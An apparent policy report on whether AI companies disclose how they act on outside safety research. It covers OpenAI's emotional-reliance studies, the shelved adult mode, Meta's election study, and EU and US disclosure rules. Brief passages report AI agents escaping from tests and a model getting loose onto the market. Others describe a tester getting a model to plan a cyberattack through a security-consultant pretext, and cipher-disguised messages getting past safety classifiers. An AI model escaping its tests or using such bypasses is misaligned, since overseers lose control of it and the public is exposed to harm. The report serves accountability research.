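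OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is hard to quantify and user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. The promise to block launches could help outside researchers, who often have worrying examples before they have firm statistics. But that promise was about OpenAI's own review process, and the company didn't say whether outside warnings would count.

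### The MIT study of emotional use

OpenAI also admitted that its research on issues such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process. Six weeks earlier, it had published a large study of emotional reliance with the MIT Media Lab. It didn't name the study in its account of the GPT-4o update, so it may have had other research in mind as well.

OpenAI's staff led the first part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which examined how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most people rarely showed signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking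 support or expressing affection, but a small number of heavy users showed some of these signs in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the size of this analysis as nearly 40 million "interactions". The closest figure in the paper is about 36 million classifications, and the researchers ran many classifiers on the same conversations. Readers of the announcement could easily think the study covered over ten times as many conversations as it did.

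The MIT team led the second part, a randomised trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, though one averaged almost 28 minutes.

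Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to end the month worse off on all four of the study's main measures. The table shows the difference in final score for someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average, adjusted for starting score, age, gender and assigned group.

| Measure | Scale | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 higher |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | 0.05 lower |
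| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 0.10 higher |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 0.04 higher |

These differences are small, and the researchers did not choose who would be a heavy user. A bad month could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

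The voice comparison is somewhat stronger because the researchers assigned voices at random. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people who used text, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. But people given a voice also talked for longer, and the comparison leaves out any effect of the extra time.

Fang and colleagues thought it was worth investigating a chatbot that becomes more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, and encourages that person to spend time with other people. But their own results give a company reason to be careful. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. OpenAI could have read the paper closely and still decided not to make its chatbot more distant.

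It isn't clear who paid for the trial. OpenAI supplied the specially configured accounts, and four of the paper's eleven authors worked there. Participants received $100 each for completing the study, or about $98,000 in total, but the acknowledgments don't list a funder.

OpenAI employees helped write the paper, so the company knew the findings before they were public. A lack of contact between researchers and the company therefore can't explain why such work was not yet part of its launch process in May. Six weeks may have been too short to turn new and mixed results into a test that could block a release.

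There is little public evidence of what the study changed. In the announcement, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab wrote that understanding how people use models "can help guide platform development". OpenAI added that it was updating its Model Spec to make ChatGPT's intended behaviour clearer, but it didn't identify a change that came from the study. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The study may have contributed, but by then the GPT-4o episode and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide had given OpenAI other strong reasons to add the test.

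### The expert council and adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a panel of outside experts to advise it on the same kinds of risk. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions* that the panel would help define healthy use of OpenAI's products for different age groups. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), its members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. By June 2026, the company's page listed six members instead of eight. OpenAI doesn't explain the change there or say whether it pays the members.

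The council could only advise. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. OpenAI said that before launching parental controls, it had asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and that their feedback had shaped the tone of the messages to parents.

Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would start allowing erotica for adults, a feature that became known as adult mode. His post surprised employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

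The council's opinion of OpenAI's plan to allow sexual chats became public in March 2026 through a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Citing unnamed people and internal documents the Journal had seen, the report says OpenAI told the council at a January meeting that it was going ahead, although members had already expressed strong reservations. According to the report, the members were furious and unanimously opposed, and they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways into the sexual chats. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

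The Decoder wrote that the council had voted unanimously, but the Journal described only unanimous opposition, so there may have been no formal vote.

OpenAI's evidence supported part of the warning. The Journal's sources said the system OpenAI planned to use to keep children out had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that error rate, it would have let in about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's employees had also listed compulsive use and emotional overreliance among the risks, which suggests the council was repeating concerns the company already had.

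A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI's age checks performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. She said the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and to monitor the long-term effects. OpenAI therefore had a response to each of the council's main concerns, but it had not published the concerns or explained publicly why it thought these measures were enough.

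In March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, planned for the first quarter, saying it wanted to prioritise other products. Later that month, on 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisers. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in place.

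The council got the result it wanted, but how much it contributed is unclear. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which also relied on the Financial Times, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. OpenAI was also cutting other projects, and had closed its video app Sora that same week. In January, when the council's objections were still private, OpenAI had told the council it was going ahead. The Journal's report had just made those objections public, which may have made them harder to ignore.

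OpenAI gave a different kind of reason. According to Android Authority, the company told the Financial Times that it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. The council had similar worries. Doing the research first is sensible, but OpenAI had already scheduled a launch before it decided to do so. The MIT study could not have settled the question, because it did not test sexual conversations and excluded people under 18.

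OpenAI chose to publish an example of advice it had followed, in which the council improved the wording of some messages to parents. The public learned only from the leak that the council had also opposed a major feature. Other panels may have had more or less success in private, and their members may have signed agreements that prevent them from saying so.

### The Facebook election study

Unlike the OpenAI cases, Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election had an outside observer who watched the company and the researchers work together. The project studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes and knowledge. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could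 Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid the academics and that they had "full operational and intellectual independence". It did cover the costs of the research.

The first papers came out in July 2023. In some of the experiments, the researchers changed what people saw in their feeds or removed reshared posts. Neither change reduced political polarisation during the study, and people who no longer saw reshared posts knew less about politics. These results were convenient for Meta because they gave it little reason to redesign the feed.

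Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the observer for Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission" in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta had said it could not block or alter unwelcome findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Wagner thought its control of the agenda had reduced the independence of the research.

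Wagner gave an example in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Meta's researchers expected the experiments with people's feeds to show no large effects, and they pushed the team to finish those papers first. The early headlines would then suggest that Facebook did little harm to democracy and needed little new regulation. A company can influence public debate this way without changing any paper. Wagner also found that Meta had mostly kept its promises to the academics, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, so his criticism was mainly of the arrangement, not of bad faith.

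One of the experiments compared Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People with the ordinary feed saw less content from untrustworthy sources. In 2024, a group led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst disputed the interpretation of this result in a letter to the journal *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation during the experiment, which temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed. Readers might therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

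Meta had announced in November 2020 that it was temporarily showing people fewer posts that its systems predicted might be misinformation. But readers of the paper could not tell from the results how much of the difference came from the normal algorithm and how much from the emergency measures. The project involved seventeen academics, a full-time company team and an observer, but the comparison still depended on what else Meta was doing to its product at the time. The assessors now starting work inside OpenAI will have a similar problem if the company changes a model or its safeguards during testing.

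## What do laws require companies to disclose about outside findings?

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe or the United States clearly requires a company to tell the public what it did with an outside finding. The European Union comes closest, with a voluntary code under which companies tell a regulator whether and how outside evaluators influenced a release. California requires large developers to publish how far outsiders took part in their tests, but not what happened as a result. A listed company can be punished under securities law for misleading investors about safety, but the law often doesn't require the company to disclose anything.

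### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has extra requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out safety measures in its Safety and Security chapter. Companies may sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

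A company that signs must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the report to describe how the company decided to go ahead with the model, including "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed the decision. For other outsiders, the company need only report "whether input from external actors informed such a decision". Measure 1.1 also requires the company's safety framework to describe in general terms "by what process" those other outsiders influence such decisions, if they do.

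If the tester who got a model to plan a cyberattack by posing as a security consultant counts as an independent external evaluator, the company would have to tell the AI Office whether and how her report influenced the release decision. It could write that it retrained the model and released it once the trick stopped working. It could probably instead write that its leaders considered all the evaluators' reports together with other evidence, because the code doesn't require a separate answer to each finding.

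An official who received the vaguer answer could partly check it. The Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's serious risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also include any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The official could therefore notice if the company's account of its decision left out an evaluator's warning. Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep track of their "key decisions" on risk, and the AI Office can ask for that information.

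The company must send the report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim report without delay, including its reasons for going ahead and the role of outside evaluators. These deadlines make it harder for the company to write its explanation after seeing how the launch went, but they give the AI Office little time to object beforehand.

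Many people in company-funded programmes do not meet the definition of an independent evaluator. Samwald and colleagues reserve the term for those who have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and whose conclusions it does not control. A fellow who lives on a company stipend would have trouble meeting that test. A paid assessor might meet it, depending on how much of its income comes from the company. The company would have to explain how the assessor's work informed a release, but it would only have to give the AI Office a yes-or-no answer about the fellow's work.

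The code generally requires outside tests as well as internal ones. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet the requirement.

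The code also covers only large-scale risks. Every signatory must consider four: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, including risks to public mental health. Unless OpenAI treated emotional dependence on ChatGPT as a large-scale risk of the model itself, the AI Office probably wouldn't learn whether the company took the well-being council's advice on adult mode into account.

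The public receives much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce these risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't have to include the reasons for going ahead or the role of outside evaluators, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The code's Transparency chapter, reproduced in full in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), covers technical documentation and only encourages companies to consider making it public.

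Outside researchers get somewhat better protection for their own findings. After a release, signatories to the code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, such as its procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contract excerpts set no such limit, but they cover testing before release, and it isn't clear that the code's limit would override them.

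Researchers may also be able to tell the authorities what they cannot publish. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include a company not retaliating against people who tell authorities about serious risks they learned of while working for it. The wording isn't limited to employees, so it might cover a contracted assessor who reported that the company had ignored a warning. But because it is only an example, it is weaker than a firm promise.

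### Who has signed, and what the Commission has done

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A copy of the Commission's list kept by AI for Less Suffering also includes Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere, and shows that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has not committed to the code's wording about outside evaluators.

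The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the digital policy commissioner, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

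Virkkunen said in an interview in Lisbon in November that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had replied, and the AI Office was studying their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

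If officials ask a company how it used outside experts, it can answer by naming them and describing their tests. Officials would have to ask separately what the company did when those experts found something wrong. The Commission has not published the questions or the replies, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked about this.

Virkkunen also told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. But the Act's rules on technical documentation refer to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which seems to allow a company to do the testing itself. The code sets a firmer requirement, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that it doesn't have to use outside experts.

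Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission may have little power over a company that ignores an outside warning about an internal model, at least until the model affects the EU market.

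In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The planned proceedings are about the escapes, not how the companies handled warnings from outside testers, though any such warnings might be revealed.

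### California's transparency law and its new rules for auditors

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The law lists these separately and doesn't require a company to explain how it uses the third parties' results in that review.

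When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could meet the last requirement by writing that three outside organisations tested the model for two weeks. It wouldn't have to add that one of them found a serious weakness, unless that result belonged to an assessment under its framework. It also wouldn't have to say what it changed as a result. The GPT-6 Astra system card names its assessors but mostly leaves out responses to their findings, and it would still seem to satisfy this part of the law easily.

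The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. A developer violates the law if it fails to produce required documents, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

These provisions could make a voluntary promise enforceable. If OpenAI's promise to include expert opinions in its Safety Advisory Group's analysis is part of the framework it publishes under SB 53, omitting an opinion could be a violation. OpenAI would not face that risk if the framework said only that the group "may" ask for advice. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise little.

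Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions. But the comparison wouldn't show how a company used a finding if the company never wrote that down.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Outside assessors and fellows don't fit that description, so they would have to rely on a contract or other laws for protection.

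In September 2026, California's governor signed two more bills about outside checks on AI systems. SB 813 covers private organisations that verify the systems' safety, and AB 1405 covers people who audit the systems. Both bills seem to be mainly about who may do this work and on what terms. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve the verifying organisations, which developers could then choose to use. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest.

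Better rules for auditors would help with some of the conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman found among assessors. A verifier could also pressure a developer to fix a fault by withholding approval until it does. Neither law appears to require the developer to publish its response to an auditor's or verifier's findings.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version largely follows SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, report on new models, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

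The 72-hour rule would rarely cover a tester's discovery that a safeguard can fail, because that is not normally an incident in itself. New York therefore seems to match California in requiring a company to describe its use of outside testers but not what it does with their findings.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. To judge whether a company followed its safety framework, an auditor will probably need some records of its decisions. For example, if the framework requires a committee to review all test results before a release, the auditor can hardly confirm that it did without the committee's papers or minutes. Those records might well show how the committee assessed an outside finding.

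How much an audit would reveal depends on the framework. If the framework merely allows the committee to consult outsiders, the auditor could read a damning report, see that the committee had disregarded it, and still conclude that the company had complied. Readers of the audit might learn nothing about the report. An annual audit would also often come after the release it concerned, and perhaps after several more.

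### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for these matters. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

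An external auditor who reports to a board committee could bring outside findings to the directors. But press accounts of the accord mention no promise to publish the auditor's conclusions or the company's response to them. A company that ignored the accord would mainly risk embarrassment, though it might also risk a lawsuit if it had told investors it was following the accord.

### What a stock market listing adds

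Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic now has to publish regular reports for investors, and it is liable for what it told them before the share sale. Google and Meta have had such duties for years.

Securities law has no special rule about outside safety research, so disclosure depends mainly on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Later statements fall under a different rule, which requires proof of intent or recklessness.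 In 2024 the Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't cover pure silence, so a company that says nothing about its assessors is safer under it than one that makes a half-true statement.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is most open to such claims. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In them, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

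In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The press coverage describes no passage about a particular outside finding or its effect on a release. The filing may contain one, but that would be unusual for a prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. This focus on investors is roughly what the law requires, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

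The warnings could still matter if Anthropic already knew of a failure. If an assessor had told it before the offering that the main safeguard on its best-selling model didn't work, and Anthropic had kept selling the model unchanged, a prospectus that warned only that safeguards might prove inadequate would have presented a known problem as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on a similar theory, because it had warned that users' data might be misused when some already had been. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without a ruling. In such a lawsuit, the investors' lawyers could demand the assessor's report and the company's internal messages about it, which hardly anyone outside the company would otherwise see.

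Most outside findings would never lead to a case like this. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a flaw would have to threaten a large product, or bring a heavy fine or a public scandal, before investors could easily call it material. A flaw that put a few hundred people in danger might not qualify. Investors also normally can't sue unless they have lost money because the share price fell.

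On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader promise to pace the training and release of the company's models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise probably adds little legal pressure. Investors might quote it in court if they learned that Anthropic had released a model against an assessor's advice, but judges often treat such general assurances as too vague to rely on.

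Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to disclose more. They could propose that the company publish its responses to outside assessors, but the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters and could defeat the proposal by themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors and can already request outside reviews, is better placed to ask for a list of those responses.

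### Rules for tests, and none for grants

These rules all concern models, incidents or investors, and the only outsiders they mention are testers and auditors. None appears to require a company to disclose what it did with research it supported through a grant or fellowship, or even to keep a list of the results.

The EU's code comes closest to requiring companies to disclose outside findings. Its examples of how to monitor a model after release include supporting scientific study with universities and independent researchers, and its examples of how to gather information about risks include literature reviews and expert panels. A company could therefore cite its grants and panels as evidence that it was complying. At most, it would then have to tell the AI Office whether such outside input had informed a decision to go ahead. If it hadn't, the code wouldn't require the company to explain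 why it hadn't used research it paid for.

A law requiring companies to respond formally to every paper they fund might mainly lead them to fund fewer papers. But without any rule, companies also don't have to respond when a fellow finds a specific, dangerous fault in a model that millions of people are using.

| Rule | Must the company say what it did with an outside finding? | Who is told | Risk of staying silent |
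|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly: signatories report whether and how independent evaluators informed the decision to go ahead | AI Office; the public gets a summary that can leave this out | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| California SB 53 | No: only the extent of third-party involvement and a summary of results | The public | None for omitting the response; up to $1 million per violation of the law's other duties |
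| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently not: they mainly concern verifiers and auditors | Not applicable | Apparently none |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not: similar to SB 53 | The public and a state office | Apparently none for omitting the response; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Not directly, though an auditor may see records of decisions | Probably the auditor | Unclear |
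| White House accord | No such promise reported | Possibly the external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| US securities law | Only if the matter is material and silence would make another statement misleading, or a specific rule requires disclosure | Investors, and so the public | Lawsuits by investors and action by the securities regulator |

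## Why can a disclosure fail to show what influence a finding had?

A company could publish its response to every outside recommendation and still leave readers unsure whether the recommendations changed anything. It might have already planned the same changes, or asked outsiders only about things it was willing to change. It may also have good reasons to withhold some responses, and those reasons tend to apply most strongly to the recommendations it rejected.

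### What the company would have done anyway

A finding's influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the finding. Outsiders can sometimes observe what the company did, but everyone has to guess what it would have done otherwise, and the company's own staff can guess much better than anyone else.

A hypothetical company receives 100 recommendations from outside researchers in a year and adopts 60. It publishes a list of the 60 changes, and a newspaper reports that it follows most of the advice it gets. But staff had already planned 45 of those changes before hearing from the researchers, so the recommendations led to only 15. Readers can't learn this from the list, because it would be the same if staff had already planned none of the changes or all 60.

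Dated internal plans would help separate these cases. If an engineer opened a ticket in March to fix a weakness and the outside report arrived in May, the idea probably didn't come from the report. Someone with access to the tickets could compare the dates for all 60 changes and publish only the totals, so the company wouldn't have to reveal the plans.

Even then the answer would be rough, because companies often drop plans. If this company normally drops a third of its planned fixes, about 15 of the 45 might not have happened without an outside push, and the outsiders' total could be as high as 30. But staff might soon have found some of the other 15 weaknesses themselves. The total also doesn't show how important each change was, since one might have delayed a launch while another corrected a chart label.

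A product change is easier to trace to a specific finding than to a broad one. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, which screen for harmful content. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including messages disguised in a cipher, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. It is unlikely that a company was about to block the same cipher anyway. But several people, possibly including a company's own staff, may suggest at about the same time that it test for emotional reliance, which makes it harder to tell whose suggestion had an influence.

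Outside reviewers can also influence a company before they find anything. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. A team that knows METR will read its risk report may fix the weakest parts beforehand. METR would then have less to recommend, and a list of the company's responses to its recommendations would not show that the expected review had prompted those fixes.

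### Who chooses the questions

A company that chooses the questions can easily achieve a high adoption rate. OpenAI set a 14-day limit on recommendations in the gpt-oss review, for example, so readers can learn little from its adoption rate there about how it would treat advice to postpone a launch. A company that adopts 20% of the advice it gets on whether to release a model might be influenced far more than one that adopts 90% of outsiders' suggestions on how to word its refusals.

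*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the topics AI companies choose for their own research. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and with known problems, such as misinformation and persuasion. A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a company paper.

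These high-risk areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medicine, while the companies published eight and nine. The gap was much smaller on accuracy, which includes coding errors and invented facts, with 24 company papers and 28 university papers. Customers notice inaccurate answers quickly, so companies have commercial reasons to study them.

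This fits the view that business interests shape the research agenda, which is how Strauss and colleagues interpret it, though they also blame the field's preoccupation with existential risk. But the difference between 4% and 6% is small, and the universities neglected these areas too. The companies published six papers on persuasion, sycophancy and similar topics, and the universities published 16, about 0.4% of each group's papers. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to general safety and reliability, 16% against 12%. University researchers may have avoided some of these subjects because they had no data on how people use the products.

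The keyword search could also miss relevant work. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or relationships with chatbots. The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use came out in March 2025, the last month the collection covers, and their titles contain none of the search terms. More importantly for outside programmes, the study covers only what companies published, so it leaves out research they paid others to do. A similar count of grants and fellowships would be better evidence, but companies would first have to publish full lists of the projects they funded and, ideally, those they turned down.

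Medicine has much stronger evidence that funding affects results. In a 2017 review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results for effectiveness about 27% more often and reached favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often. Flaws that the usual checks of study methods can detect did not explain the difference.

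A drug company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor, or with too low a dose of a strong one. Similarly, AI safety researchers might competently test a chatbot's effect on loneliness over one week, even though any harm would take six months to appear. A methodology reviewer who checked only whether they had carried out the test correctly would miss the problem.

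The percentages for drug trials do not carry over to AI safety research. A drug company almost always hopes its trial will show that the drug works. An AI company that pays people to attack a safeguard before launch may want them to succeed, because it can still repair the safeguard cheaply. Drug trials are also similar enough to compare in bulk, whereas a hacking test and a survey of teenagers have no common measure of a favourable result. AI safety research does not appear to have a review comparable to Cochrane's.

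Social media research may be a closer comparison. O'Connor writes in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026) that recently released court documents contain explicit plans by Meta to bias studies through their design. O'Connor points out that scientists make many choices when they design a study. A funder who influences those choices can bias the results while leaving the researchers free to publish whatever they find.

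### Trade secrets and misuse

Competitors could learn from a detailed account of how a company responded to a finding. If OpenAI explained how it had retrained a model to resist a jailbreak, rivals could copy the method. Readers can judge whether the finding mattered without knowing the method, but they do need to know that OpenAI retrained the model because of the finding, and how often the jailbreak worked before and afterwards.

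The summaries that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models would protect secrets in the same way. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but did not publish how it divides its computing power between projects.

The internal plans that would best show a finding's influence are also among a company's most sensitive documents, because they reveal what it intends to build. Summaries can't fully solve this problem. A company could let a trusted outsider read the plans, but the public would have to rely on that person's word.

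The risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy before a weakness is fixed than after. A company can describe most repairs once it has made them. But if it decided not to fix a weakness, perhaps because the repair would make the model useless for honest customers, attackers might learn where to start from a precise explanation. So a company can have a good security reason to say least about its decisions to leave weaknesses unfixed, which are the ones the public would most like to understand.

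A company could still say that it left one jailbreak unfixed, considered it unlikely to cause serious harm and will test it again in three months. That would give an attacker little help. Readers couldn't check the judgement, but they would at least know that the company had made it.

### When research becomes evidence

Companies also worry that a record of warnings will be used against them in court, and Meta's recent trials have given them reason to. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), which describes court filings by American school districts. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the research instead of publishing it, and later told Congress that it could not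 quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to the filings, however, staff had privately assured Nick Clegg, then the head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. Everyone agrees that Meta ended the study, but part of the dispute is whether it would have done so if the results had been favorable.

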